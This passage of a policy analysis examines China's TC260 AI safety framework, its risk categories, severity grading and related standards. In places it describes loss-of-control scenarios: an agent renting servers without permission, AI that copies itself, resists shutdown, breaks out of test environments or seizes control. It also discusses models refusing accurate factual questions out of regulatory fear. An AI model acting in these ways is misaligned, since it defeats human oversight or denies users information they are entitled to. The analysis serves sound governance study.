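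TC260 promises, in the first of its principles, timely measures against risks that threaten national security, harm the public interest or infringe individuals' rights. These interests belong to the state, society and the individual respectively. TC260 doesn't state which of them each entry protects, but the wording of most entries points to one or two.

| Entry | What it protects | Main interest | Branch in 1.0 | Branch in 2.0 |
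|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or illegal content | Accurate and lawful output | All three | Application | Application |
| Deepfakes and unlabelled AI | The ability to tell real from fake | Individual | Application | Application |
| Information cocoons | A varied supply of information | Individual, society | Application | Probably application |
| Cognitive warfare | Public opinion and sovereignty | State | Application | Probably application |
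| Discrimination | Equal treatment | Individual | Application | Derivative |
| Intelligence divide | Fair access to AI | Society | Application | Probably derivative |
| Traditional social order | Stability in work, family and education | Society, state | Application | Derivative |
| Weaker learning and creativity | The ability to think independently | Individual, society | Only touched on | Derivative |
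| Research ethics | Proper conduct of science | Society | Absent | Derivative |
| Emotional dependence | Users' feelings and behaviour | Individual | Absent | Derivative |

Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun contrasts the new derivative section with "cognitive confrontation", so the two cognitive entries probably stayed in the application branch. The intelligence divide shared an entry with discrimination and probably moved with it. A separate entry on biased models remains among the inherent risks.

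Version 3.0 keeps all three branches. TC260 now defines derivative risks by AI's effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethical norms. This definition fits most of the last six rows. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, reports that ideological security, cognitive warfare, information cocoons and the intelligence divide remain on the list. It also mentions damage to cultural diversity.

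### False, illegal and deceptive content

The main content entry in version 1.0, 3.2.1(a), covers AI-generated material that spreads falsehoods and bias, leaks private information or infringes other people's rights. TC260 says such material threatens citizens' lives and property, national security and "ideological security". It adds that a model without robust safeguards may produce "illegal or damaging information" when a user's input is harmful.

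False content and illegal content need different checks. A wrong train timetable is false but legal, while an accurate guide to making a bomb may be illegal. A developer can check the timetable against the railway's own. To identify illegal content, the developer has to know what the state forbids, which can change even when the facts don't.

Only one of the 26 entries, this one, mentions "ideological security", and TC260 doesn't define the term. In Chinese official usage, it means protecting the Communist Party's guiding beliefs from rival ideas. A chatbot could therefore threaten ideological security by answering a history question accurately or expressing a harmless opinion.

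The next entry, 3.2.1(b), concerns deception about what is real. If a criminal copies a manager's face and voice for a video call and persuades an accountant to transfer money, the case belongs under both this entry and the one on crime. The fraud harms the accountant and her employer, but it isn't a cognitive risk in TC260's sense, because the criminal only needs her to believe one false thing for a few minutes.

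TC260 attributes this risk partly to AI output that isn't clearly labelled. Labels help honest users, but fraudsters will leave them off, so detecting fakes matters more in this case. Version 2.0 calls for deepfake detection tools, according to a commentary by Hong Yanqing that Jiang cites. Officials would use the tools to verify sources and cross-check suspicious material, for example when disclosing government information or collecting evidence for courts. These uses protect public institutions better than they protect individual targets of fraud, such as an accountant on a video call.

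### What people believe and attend to

An information cocoon forms when a service learns what someone likes and shows them little else. In 3.2.3(a), TC260 describes AI that analyses users' needs, intentions, preferences and habits, and then offers them tailored information.

This risk needs its own entry because content filters can miss it. If a user often stops to read about violent crime, a recommendation feed may fill up with such stories until she thinks her city is much more dangerous than it is. Each story could be true and legal, so a filter would have no reason to remove it, even though the selection as a whole misleads her.

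The same feed could also discriminate by showing advertisements for well-paid jobs only to men. This case falls under ethical risks because the main harm is to women's opportunities. A regulator would have to examine one user's feed over time to find the information cocoon, and compare different users' feeds to find the discrimination.

The entry on information cocoons mainly concerns harm to the individual, though TC260 adds that AI can analyse "mainstream public awareness over a certain period". A company could use that knowledge to sell products or influence politics. The matching measure, 4.2.3(b), calls for strict steps against the abuse of systems that profile users' identity, preferences and "personal mindset". This addresses the cause of the cocoon and also protects privacy. But the measure doesn't call for services to show people a wider range of material, and a company could argue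 that an ordinary personalised feed isn't abuse.

Cognitive warfare, at 3.2.3(b), is a deliberate attempt to influence how a population thinks. In *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响*, a study of generative AI and international security, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2025) write that the technology makes such campaigns by various international actors more effective because it produces persuasive material quickly and in large quantities. They add that it lets messages evolve faster than human writers could manage and pollutes the supply of information for a long time. They expect this to deepen divisions between states and increase the risk of conflict.

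Their second point is a reason to separate cognitive warfare from false content. If a foreign government runs thousands of fake accounts before an election, a moderator who deletes one false post has dealt with a content risk, but the government can reword the message and post it from other accounts within minutes. It can also post only true stories, repeating those that make voters angriest. TC260's wording covers both tactics because it warns of bots gaining "discourse power" (influence over how people talk about a subject) and "agenda-setting power" (influence over which subjects they discuss).

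Read literally, the entry's condemnation of interference in the internal affairs and sovereignty of "other countries" would apply to a Chinese campaign abroad as much as to a foreign campaign in China. But the sentence about bots doesn't mention foreigners, so it would also cover a local company that used bots to bury complaints about its products, or residents who used them to campaign against a new factory.

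TC260's specific measure against cognitive warfare is research into tests for AI-generated content. Such tests would help expose fake photographs but would be less useful for identifying a propaganda campaign, because propagandists can write posts by hand and ordinary people use AI to improve their own writing.

The cognitive group combines the harm from feeds, which is a commercial side effect, with influence campaigns, which are hostile acts. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* instead has one class for the integrity of information and another for social cognition and structural risks. The second class covers imbalances that build up through long and widespread use of AI. Feeds fit this class better than influence campaigns, which can do their damage in the week before a vote. TC260's grouping is still useful for studying how AI affects people's minds, but feeds need gradual design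 changes, while a campaign may need a response the same day.

### Discrimination and the intelligence divide

In 3.2.4(a), TC260 warns that AI can analyse people's behaviour, personality, and social and economic status, sort them into groups and treat those groups unequally, causing "systematical and structural" discrimination. For example, an insurer might charge more to everyone whose shopping habits resemble those of poor customers, including people who have never made a claim. The entry covers both unfair decisions about individuals and the creation of a permanent underclass.

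The second half of the entry concerns the intelligence divide, which TC260 says AI would widen "among regions", without specifying whether these are provinces or parts of the world. If a Shanghai hospital can afford an excellent diagnostic system and a village clinic can't, rural patients are worse off even though nobody has profiled or rejected them.

Discrimination and the divide share an entry but need almost opposite remedies. A regulator can reduce discrimination by restricting certain uses of AI, whereas narrowing the divide requires making AI more widely available. In the section on ethical risks, TC260 asks developers to filter training data and verify outputs, which may make the insurer's system fairer but does not help the clinic.

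Version 2.0 keeps the concern about discrimination, and SESEC lists "bias amplification" among the derivative risks. Moving bias to this category makes sense when prejudice spreads as thousands of companies adopt similar systems, but less sense when one identifiable use by a single insurer directly harms its customers.

### The traditional social order

TC260's entry on the social order, 3.2.4(b), is harder to read as protecting any particular person. It says that AI may change industry and transform "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education", which would challenge the stability of the traditional social order. Version 2.0 repeats this but treats falling demand for labour separately.

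The entry doesn't explain how AI would change views on fertility. Perhaps young people who fear losing their jobs to AI would postpone having children, or some would prefer an AI companion to a partner. Those worried about their jobs might well want help. But a woman who decides she doesn't want children has suffered no harm, yet the entry still counts the change in her views as part of the risk.

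Society has an interest in such changes. If birth rates fall, fewer workers have to support more pensioners. If parents stop believing in university, they may be making a sensible choice for their own child, but the country could end up with too few doctors. The problem is that TC260 mentions only stability and not these specific effects.

Chinese regulators use the word "ethical" broadly. Draft measures on the ethics of AI research and development, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, list "public order" alongside human health, human dignity, the environment and sustainable development. On this view, ethics includes duties to the community as well as respect for individuals, which explains why TC260 placed fertility beside discrimination. This broad definition doesn't give companies guidance on how to address either risk.

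### Learning, research and emotional dependence

Version 2.0 raises a more precise concern about education. Sheehan and Singer quote its warning that reliance on AI could erode "independent learning, research, and creative capacity". A student who lets a chatbot write every essay may get better marks but learn less. If most students do the same, the country will have fewer people who can produce original research.

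In everyday English, this would be a cognitive risk, but TC260 uses "cognitive" for what people believe and pay attention to. A student can hold accurate beliefs while getting worse at forming new ones. The harm is slow and collective, which is a good reason to class it as derivative. According to Geopolitechs, version 2.0 includes guidance for users on avoiding overuse, though a student with a deadline may ignore it.

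The entry on research ethics concerns sensitive fields such as biology and genetics, where Sheehan and Singer describe new risks as biological information becomes more widely accessible. For example, a small company might use AI to predict diseases from people's genes without their informed consent. This differs from the biological weapons entry because the company doesn't intend to make a weapon, but both cases could involve the same knowledge and software. Ethics committees are the obvious safeguard, and the draft measures that CSET translated apply to scientific research as well as technology development. But the committees would do little about people working outside the institutions that have them.

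Emotional dependence is the clearest example of a new risk to the individual. In the passage that Jiang quotes, the framework warns that products with "human-like interaction" can make users emotionally dependent, which then shapes their behaviour and creates social and ethical risks.

A lonely teenager might talk to a companion chatbot every night. If the chatbot tells no lies and produces nothing illegal, the content entries don't apply. It resembles an information cocoon, since it adapts to him and may crowd out other voices, but the main danger is his attachment to it. He may stop seeing his friends, or follow bad advice because he trusts the chatbot more than his parents.

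In *我们还是理性人吗？* ("Are We Still Rational People?"), a Fudan University report on American regulation of such products, Xin Yanyan and colleagues (2026) describe growing risks of dependence and even manipulation. They point to suicides among young users in the United States that led to lawsuits such as Garcia v. Character.AI. These lawsuits don't prove that chatbots caused the deaths, but they show that the concern isn't peculiar to China.

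In version 3.0, TC260 lists emotional dependence and manipulation among the application risks of embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a care robot) and links them to human-like design and psychological injury. This category fits the teenager's case better than the derivative branch did, although he can become just as attached to a phone app.

### Social protection or political control

Critics can read these entries as political control of speech presented as safety. They can point to the terms "ideological security", "illegal" information, "discourse power" and the "traditional social order". Each can be used to protect those in power from criticism or change, without evidence that an individual has been harmed.

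The CAC guides the framework and also regulates what Chinese internet users may see, so "information safety" probably covers more than accuracy. According to Sheehan and Singer, China's binding AI rules have mainly been driven by control over politically sensitive content, while privacy, discrimination and effects on work have been secondary concerns. They don't expect that to change. They also say that version 2.0 reflects fears about the party's ability to control the information environment.

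OhmyNews extends the argument to the whole list, saying that Americans see AI risk as technology escaping human control, while China sees it as escaping the order of the state and society. It also cites version 3.0's principles for trustworthy AI, which include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. Those principles clearly serve states, but the contrast doesn't fit every risk on the list. A teenager's dependence on a chatbot or a student's loss of creativity doesn't threaten the state in any obvious way.

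Other wording supports the view that TC260 wants to prevent recognised social harms. It refers to citizens' lives and property, structural discrimination and the profiling of people's minds. The discrimination entry doesn't specify who is discriminating, so in principle it covers a police force that singles out an ethnic minority as well as a company that overcharges one. None of this wording would be necessary if the only aim were political control. Most of the additions in version 2.0 concern work, education, research and personal relationships, which strengthens this reading.

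The order of the interests to be protected has also changed. In version 1.0, TC260 listed national security first and individuals last. In version 2.0, the public's lawful rights come first, followed by the public interest, national security and human survival. This is weak evidence of a change in priorities, because TC260 may only have reordered the list from small to large.

Both readings are right about some entries. Discrimination and emotional dependence are social harms by almost any standard, while ideological security is a political aim. TC260's omissions are better evidence of its intentions. None of the 26 entries in version 1.0 covers the harm of wrongly suppressing accurate information. A model that refuses to answer a factual question about an epidemic also fails its users, and a company that fears the regulator has a strong incentive to make its model refuse too often.

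The main content entry is the hardest case because it covers threats to both citizens' lives and ideological security in one sentence. A chatbot company could cite it to justify blocking either a fake cancer cure or accurate criticism of a hospital policy. TC260 gives no rule for telling the two apart.

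## How severity is graded, and where catastrophe fits

TC260's categories sort risks by their source ("inherent" or "application") and by the area of life they affect ("cyberspace", "real-world", "cognitive" or "ethical"). They don't reflect severity, such as the difference between a fake cancer cure that might kill one reader and an engineered virus that could kill millions.

Single entries also cover harms of very different sizes. In 3.2.2(a) of version 1.0, TC260 puts threats to users' personal safety and to socioeconomic stability in one sentence, so one misdiagnosed patient and a national blackout fall under the same risk. The entry on uncontrollable AI covers both an agent that rents a server without permission, which fits its opening words, and an attempt to seize control from humans, which it describes at the end.

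Neither version has a category for catastrophic risks, and both put weapons and loss of control in different groups. Version 2.0's derivative category comes closest to covering very large harms, because its risks affect society as a whole. But it also includes falling demand for labour and leaves out nuclear weapons.

It makes more sense to list each kind of risk once and measure severity on a separate scale than to sort the risks by severity. A hallucination can waste a minute of someone's time or shut down a power station, so a list sorted by severity would need an entry for hallucination at every level.

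Some Western rules single out the most serious risks. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must always consider four "specified systemic risks". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety policies, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. California's Senate Bill 53 instead sets a threshold of harm. It covers certain kinds of incident in which an advanced model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research point out that both texts address loss of control. TC260 lists risks similar to the EU's four but doesn't set them apart as a group.

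### Tiered management in version 1.0

Version 1.0 has no severity scale, but governance measure 5.1 calls for "tiered and category-based management". The authorities would grade AI systems by their features, functions and application scenarios, and test them according to "AI risk levels". TC260 doesn't say how many levels there should be or what would put a system in each.

The same measure calls for registering both systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold and systems that organisations use in specific industries. Registered systems would need safety protection at every stage from design to maintenance. TC260 gives no figure for the threshold and doesn't name the industries.

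Computing and reasoning capacities would also need different thresholds. A regulator can estimate how much computing power a developer used to train a model, but has to test the model to find out how well it reasons. A threshold based only on computing power would cover large general models but miss small specialised ones. That weakness became more important within a year, when the drafters revised the framework partly because of small, capable models.

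TC260 applies measure 5.1 only to application risks. This is reasonable, because nobody can tell how much harm a flaw in a model will do without knowing what people use the model for. In guideline 6.3(a), TC260 also asks users in key sectors (government departments, operators of critical infrastructure and bodies that affect public health) to assess and grade the risks of their own AI projects. A hospital following this advice in 2024 would have had to create its own grades.

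### Three factors and five levels

Version 2.0 adds a scale for risks. SESEC lists its five levels, from the mildest to the worst, as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on three factors:

- The application scenario is what people use the AI for, such as diagnosing patients or recommending songs.
- The level of intelligence is how capable the AI is.
- The scale of application is how widely people use it.

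Version 1.0 already used the scenario as a basis for grading. In version 2.0, intelligence is a more specific version of the earlier "features" and "functions", and scale is new.

SESEC doesn't report a definition or a numerical limit for any level, and neither do Sheehan and Singer, who call the system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". The CAC's own description was also modest: it announced that version 2.0 is "exploring risk grading methods" (translation by Geopolitechs).

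The framework leaves much of the detail to each sector's regulators and asks them to adopt the grading system and adapt it. A health regulator could decide what counts as a major risk in a hospital, and a financial regulator could do the same for banks. These regulators know their sectors far better than a cybersecurity committee does, but "major" could then mean ten deaths in one sector and a day's interruption in another. Some of the gravest risks also have no obvious sector. A model that helps design viruses might concern the authorities for health, science, defence and the internet, and each could expect another to grade the risk.

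SESEC says the grades allow "more targeted safety measures", but neither account links a specific duty to any level. The top level, for example, doesn't come with a ban on release. Because the framework is voluntary, firm consequences would have to come from elsewhere, such as the national grading standard that TC260 started to organise ten days later.

The names of the levels may come from Chinese emergency management. According to AI Safety in China, the guide to AI emergencies that TC260 published on 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0, grades incidents as general, significant, major or especially major. The upper four levels of the risk scale look like different translations of the same four terms, with "low" added at the bottom.

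The guide grades incidents after they happen, by the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Its example for the top tier is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and for the tier below, a mass leak of sensitive personal data. These examples would help a company more than the names of the risk levels alone. But the guide deals with harmful content, data security and cyberattacks. AI Safety in China found no reference in it to loss of control, or to dangerous misuse other than cyberattacks, so even this more detailed scale was not designed for the worst cases.

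### What the factors leave out

Risk managers usually ask how bad an event would be and how likely it is. Version 2.0's three factors are only indirect evidence of either. The scenario suggests how much a mistake would matter, the level of intelligence suggests what the AI could do, and the scale suggests how many people it could reach.

CAICT ranks risks directly by severity and likelihood. According to AI Safety in China, it gives high priority to risks with grave consequences that already appear in current systems. It could give low priority to uses that are still at the proof-of-concept stage, or to risks that haven't yet threatened the physical world. This method has its own weakness with unprecedented disasters, but it at least lets people who disagree with a ranking see whether they disagree about severity or likelihood.

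Version 2.0's factors also describe AI applications better than they describe risks. A grader who considered only a chatbot's main purpose, level of intelligence and number of users would give the same grade to the risk that it leaks personal data and the risk that its users become emotionally dependent on it. To grade each risk separately, a sector regulator would have to add a factor about the harm itself, although SESEC presents the change from version 1.0 as a move from grading systems to grading risks.

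### Three illustrations

The result also depends on how a regulator combines the factors, and neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer report a rule for this. The table shows illustrative, unofficial scores from 1 to 5 on each factor for three imaginary products: a triage tool that 30 hospitals use to sort emergency patients by urgency, a companion chatbot with 100 million users, and a capable open-weight biology model with 200 users.

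| Product | Scenario | Intelligence | Scale | Average | Highest score | Product of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital triage tool | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.0 | 4 | 24 |
| Companion chatbot | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.3 | 5 | 30 |
| Open-weight biology model | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.3 | 5 | 20 |

If the regulator averages the scores and rounds the result, all three are rated "considerable", so the grade doesn't distinguish them. If the highest score decides, the triage tool is rated "major" and the other two "extremely serious". If the regulator multiplies the scores, the biology model ranks last.

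The triage tool is the easiest to grade. It might send a patient with a heart attack to the back of the queue, and the hospital can estimate how often this happens by comparing the tool's decisions with those of experienced nurses. Each mistake harms at most one patient. A higher grade would make sense if every hospital in the country used the same tool, because a single faulty update could then affect all of them on the same day.

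The companion chatbot shows why scale belongs in the system. Talking to it may be harmless for nearly every user, but if one in 100,000 of its 100 million users came to serious harm each year, that would be 1,000 people. A regulator who looked only at individual conversations would probably miss the problem.

The developer of the biology model may know of 200 researchers who use it, but the total number of users is uncertain because anyone can copy an open-weight model and pass it on. Most people at risk from an engineered virus don't use the model. If "scale" means the number of people who could be harmed, the model should score 5 instead of 1.

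Grades for intelligence could also go out of date quickly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in August 2026 that risk indices on the organisation's monitoring platform had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. A grade from the previous year would be of little use for judging such models.

### Whether scale hides rare disasters

A scale factor that counts users can badly underrate a rare but vast harm. Suppose each of the biology model's 200 users has a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing an outbreak that kills a million people. The chance of an outbreak would then be about one in 500 each year, and expected deaths would be about 2,000 a year. That is twice the number of people the companion chatbot would seriously harm, although the chatbot has 500,000 times as many users.

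These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows that a model with few users can still pose a large risk. Experience is also a poor guide here, because the regulator would see the chatbot's victims every year, while the biology model would most likely go decades without causing a death.

Counting users still has some merit. More users usually means more people with bad intentions, and a terrorist is more likely to come across a famous model than an obscure one. The number of users is also much easier to check than the chance of an outbreak. But the scale factor needs a rule that lets a dangerous scenario override a small scale, so that the other two factors can still produce a high grade. Averaging or multiplying the scores wouldn't do this, because a small scale would still pull the grade down.

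Jia and colleagues sort risks into high, medium and low using a modified form of DREAD, a method from software security. The original DREAD scores the damage an attack would do separately from the number of users it would affect, two things that the term "scale" can confuse. It also scores how easily an attacker could repeat the attack, carry it out and discover the weakness. But it averages the five scores, so here too, low scores for everything else can offset an extreme score for damage.

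Another approach is to start with the worst outcome. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, according to the Future of Life Institute. One criterion in Meta's framework of July 2025 is whether the outcome would be irreparable. Neither test depends on how many customers a product has. Irreparability would also be a useful addition to version 2.0's factors, because it separates deaths from harms that can be compensated, such as a bank's wrong decision about a customer.

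A few months before version 2.0 appeared, Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, made a similar case in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*. He argues that existing research treats the dangers of AI too much like ordinary social risks. He uses a "Chernobyl accident" in AI as a metaphor for what policymakers should prevent, and proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and fault-tolerant backup systems. A regulator could apply these ideas without adding a new category of risk, by asking for the worst credible outcome of each entry on TC260's list.

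Testing a model's abilities would also help. CAICT has already done this for cyberattacks, rating two of 15 open-source programming models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". When non-experts asked for attack code, the models produced working code in 32.7% of attempts. Similar tests of a biology model could reveal a danger while the model still had only 200 users, although they wouldn't show how likely any of those users was to attack.

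### Weapons beside information cocoons

TC260 doesn't necessarily give weapons of mass destruction and information cocoons equal weight just because they are on the same list. The closing table in version 1.0 assigns both risks the same five governance measures, but it is a poor guide to importance. It cites three technical measures for cognitive warfare, two for weapons and only one for uncontrollable AI, and TC260 surely doesn't consider cognitive warfare the worst of these.

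The list does not rank its risks. This is harmless in a checklist meant to ensure that nothing is forgotten, but it becomes a problem when a company can afford only some of the measures. A developer could address 24 of the 26 risks, leave out weapons and uncontrollable AI, and claim to have covered more than 90% of the list.

Some of version 1.0's wording suggests a ranking. The weapons entry is the only one where TC260 refers to "serious risks". In its countermeasures, TC260 also calls nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles "high-risk" fields, and describes making such weapons as a high-risk use of AI. It doesn't call information cocoons or uncontrollable AI high-risk.

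In version 2.0, the ranking comes partly from the principle on preventing loss of control, which singles out threats to human survival. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun describes national security, social stability and human survival as a "bottom line", meaning a limit that nobody may cross, so he ranks them above other interests. But he puts social stability beside human survival, and a government can see either a protest or a pandemic as a threat to stability.

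The principle and the grading system could also lead to different conclusions about the same model. An experimental model that has never left the laboratory has no outside users and no application yet, so two of the three factors would suggest a low grade. But if it could copy itself and resist shutdown, the principle would make it one of the most important cases in the framework. The grading system seems to suit products already in use, while the worst risks may need attention before there is a product.

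How regulators act may matter more than either. Sheehan and Singer treat the government's priorities among the nearly thirty risks as an open question, although content control has come first in binding rules so far. In a 2025 *Science* article summarised by AI Safety in China, Chinese legal and industry experts explain that the country's AI rules focus on companies that provide services and exempt scientific research and the open release of models. Under such rules, the companion chatbot's provider would have binding duties, while the biology model's developer might have none. The experts mention "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models and suggest more caution with the most advanced ones.

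## Standards built on the list, and version 3.0

TC260's framework doesn't require anyone to act on the risks it lists. Companies have to address a risk once a regulator writes a rule about it or a standards body writes a test they need to pass. Since 2024, this has happened for only some of the listed risks.

TC260 began by publishing a draft AI Safety Standards System in January 2025, four months after version 1.0. It sets out the standards that would put the framework into practice. The draft is not binding, and the standards it includes may never be finished.

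The code of a Chinese national standard shows whether it is mandatory. "GB" marks a mandatory standard, "GB/T" a recommended one and "GB/Z" a guidance document. The CAC's regulations are separate from these standards and are binding.

| Entry | Instrument | Binding or not | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and unlabelled AI content | Labelling rules, with a mandatory standard on the format of labels | Binding | In effect 1 September 2025 |
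| False or illegal content, discrimination | Safety standard for generative AI services | Recommended, but regulators rely on it | In effect 1 November 2025 |
| Improper training data, careless data labelling | Two standards on training data and its labelling | Recommended | In effect 1 November 2025 |
| Emotional dependence | Rules on human-like AI | Binding | In effect 15 July 2026 |
| Incidents involving content, data or cyberattacks | Emergency-response guide | Voluntary | Published 22 September 2025 |
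| All risks, by severity | National grading standard | Planned | Work began in September 2025 |
| Agents that act beyond their operators' control | Policy on AI agents | Government policy, not a regulation | Issued 8 May 2026 |
| The same | National standard on agent safety | Mandatory once finished | In drafting, September 2026 |
| Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | The framework only | Voluntary | 2024 onwards |
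| AI that replicates itself or seizes control | The framework only | Voluntary | 2024 onwards |

### The tests for generative AI

The safety standard for generative AI services probably turns more of the list into tests than any other document. It is a recommended standard, so a company can legally ignore it. But the CAC's 2023 rules require a company to complete a safety assessment before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. The standard describes what a good assessment looks like, and a company that ignored it would have to convince the regulator some other way.

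An appendix lists 31 risks in five classes:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, separatism, extremism, obscenity and harmful falsehoods
- discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health
- commercial violations, such as breaches of copyright and leaks of trade secrets
- violations of people's rights, including their privacy and reputation
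- inaccurate or unreliable answers in services with special safety needs, such as medical advice.

The 31 items do not include weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. The item on extremism would cover a chatbot that praised a terrorist attack. A correct recipe for a nerve agent might fall under a catch-all item for content that other laws prohibit, but a company could pass a test based on this list without anyone asking its model for such a recipe.

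TC260 knew about both dangers when it wrote the tests. The national standard was developed from a technical document published in February 2024, seven months before version 1.0 of the framework. In that document, TC260 advised providers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons. This advice was separate from the 31 risks, and TC260 provided no test for it.

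The 2024 document did, by contrast, set numerical thresholds for the content tests. A company had to assemble at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of them. It also needed at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model could refuse no more than 5% of those. Unlike the framework's own list, the second test gives companies a reason not to block everything sensitive. However, a company that writes its own questions can choose easy ones.

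Two more standards took effect on the same day as the one for generative AI services. One covers the data that developers use to train and adapt models, and the other covers the people who label it. Careless labelling takes up only one line in version 1.0, but it now has its own national standard. It was easy to standardise because engineers already know how to check labels.

### Labels and human-like AI

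The labelling rules apply to text, images, sound and video. AI service providers must put one label where people can see or hear it and another in the file's metadata, the hidden information stored with the file. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users if they find other signs that AI made the content.

The rules on human-like AI turn a much newer entry on the list, emotional dependence, into law. The drafters added it in September 2025, the CAC published draft rules in December, and the final rules took effect in July 2026. In the draft, the CAC proposed that providers remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and that a person take over the conversation if a user threatens suicide. A company can test both measures before it releases a chatbot, but would find emotional dependence itself much harder to measure.

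A binding rule came only ten months after the list, but the list may not have caused it. The CAC guided the framework and wrote the rules, so both may reflect a concern it already had.

### Whether catastrophic risks stayed advisory

The table roughly matches the rules in force, which are binding on content risks but leave catastrophic risks as advice. The list doesn't fully explain this, because the CAC was regulating AI content before TC260 had listed any risks. Outlook India reports that Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and released several major products after the rules took effect that August. Emotional dependence is a better example of a risk that became subject to binding rules after it was listed, and it isn't mainly about illegal content.

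Other laws still cover weapons that the AI rules leave out. Making a nerve agent is the same crime whether the maker used a chatbot or a textbook, and export controls apply to the materials. But those laws apply to the person who makes or trades the weapon. None of the instruments in the table requires a developer to test, before release, whether its model would help someone make one.

China also added a passage on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in a 2025 revision. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the passage created no new binding obligations for developers and didn't directly address misuse such as cyberattacks. The newsletter describes the revision as part of a wider strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law.

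The best evidence against the claim is a policy on AI agents that the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology jointly issued on 8 May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as highly significant because Chinese regulators had until then treated agents as one more application of language models. Outlook India reports that the policy asks developers to guard against "operational loss of control" and says users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and should keep the final say.

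China has begun drafting a mandatory standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI says would be the first of its kind in the world. If the drafters include a test of whether an operator can stop an agent, companies will have to be able to prevent one kind of loss of control. The drafters could instead limit the standard to passwords and permissions, which are easier to check. OhmyNews mentions a finished document on agents' identities, GB/Z 185-2026, but the GB/Z prefix marks it as guidance.

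Officials have also been speaking more openly about the extreme risks. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong warned about models that break out of their test environments. On 10 September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. The mention of biology matters because the binding rules and the generative AI standard cover it so little. In July, President Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that AI should "always remain under human control" and asked the authorities to watch the intrinsic and derivative risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

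A speech sets no requirements for developers, but it can show the people who write standards what to work on. However, senior officials emphasise different things. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI in a government magazine on 13 September. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* lists his six risks: threats to political security, stronger cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign technological monopolies, strain on the way the state governs society, and changes in warfare. He put political security first and did not include AI escaping human control or bioterrorism.

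Companies may also act without a binding rule. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported from its monitoring platform that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. If so, a mandatory standard might make more difference for loss of control than for misuse, the catastrophic risk on which developers already seem to be making some progress.

So the claim is correct about the law as of September 2026, but the agent standard may soon make it partly wrong. China has no comparable standard forthcoming for weapons.

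### The grading standard

The grading standard could have settled some of this by attaching duties to the highest levels of risk. A year after TC260 started organising the standard, the grading principles were still an appendix to the framework. According to OhmyNews, the framework is meant to lead to national standards, and these to detailed rules for each industry, which companies then use to grade their own systems. Without the national standard, each industry has to start from general principles.

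### Why TC260 wrote version 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week in Jinan. The CAC again guided the work. Xinhua names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre among the drafters, but does not mention CNCERT/CC, which led the drafting of version 2.0.

In the preface, TC260 attributes the revision to the abilities models had gained in a year. They could plan longer tasks, remember more and reason through harder problems, and ordinary people had started using them as office assistants and on "agent phones". AI was moving from "answering questions" to "performing tasks". TC260 says this had made cyberattacks more automated and let dangers in cyberspace spread into the physical world.

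The legal scholar Wen Yuheng describes the same change in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). He says people copied the real world into cyberspace in the internet era, but an agent's actions in cyberspace now affect the real world. For example, an agent that misunderstands a request about a warehouse may order a thousand unwanted pallets, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer.

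The release also came shortly before President Xi was due to meet President Trump. Concordia AI connected the two in its 23 September newsletter, "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump". But the cybersecurity week is held every September, and TC260 released version 1.0 at the same event with no summit approaching, so the timing is weak evidence of why it wrote the document.

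### The branches and entries of version 3.0

Version 3.0 keeps the inherent, application and derivative branches, but TC260 now justifies each with a different description of AI. As a product of information technology, AI has flaws, which are the inherent risks. As a tool, it is open to mistakes, abuse and malicious use, which are the application risks. As a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, it affects society, nature, culture and ethics, which produces the derivative risks.

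This is neater than the explanation in version 1.0 because each branch now follows from a view of what AI is, but it doesn't make individual cases much easier to classify. The table shows all 17 inherent entries and the first three groups in the application branch.

| Branch | Group | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models | Hallucination; unreliable safeguards; attacks through inputs or altered models; behaviour that departs from what people expect |
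| | Algorithms | Poor explainability; bias; weak robustness |
| | Data | Improper content; unclear sources; poor labelling; poisoning; improper handling; false information about individuals; flawed synthetic data |
| | Computing facilities and operating environment | Computing power; software components; supply chains |
| Application | Agents | Misused identities and permissions; faulty reasoning and planning; compromised tools; faulty or stolen memory |
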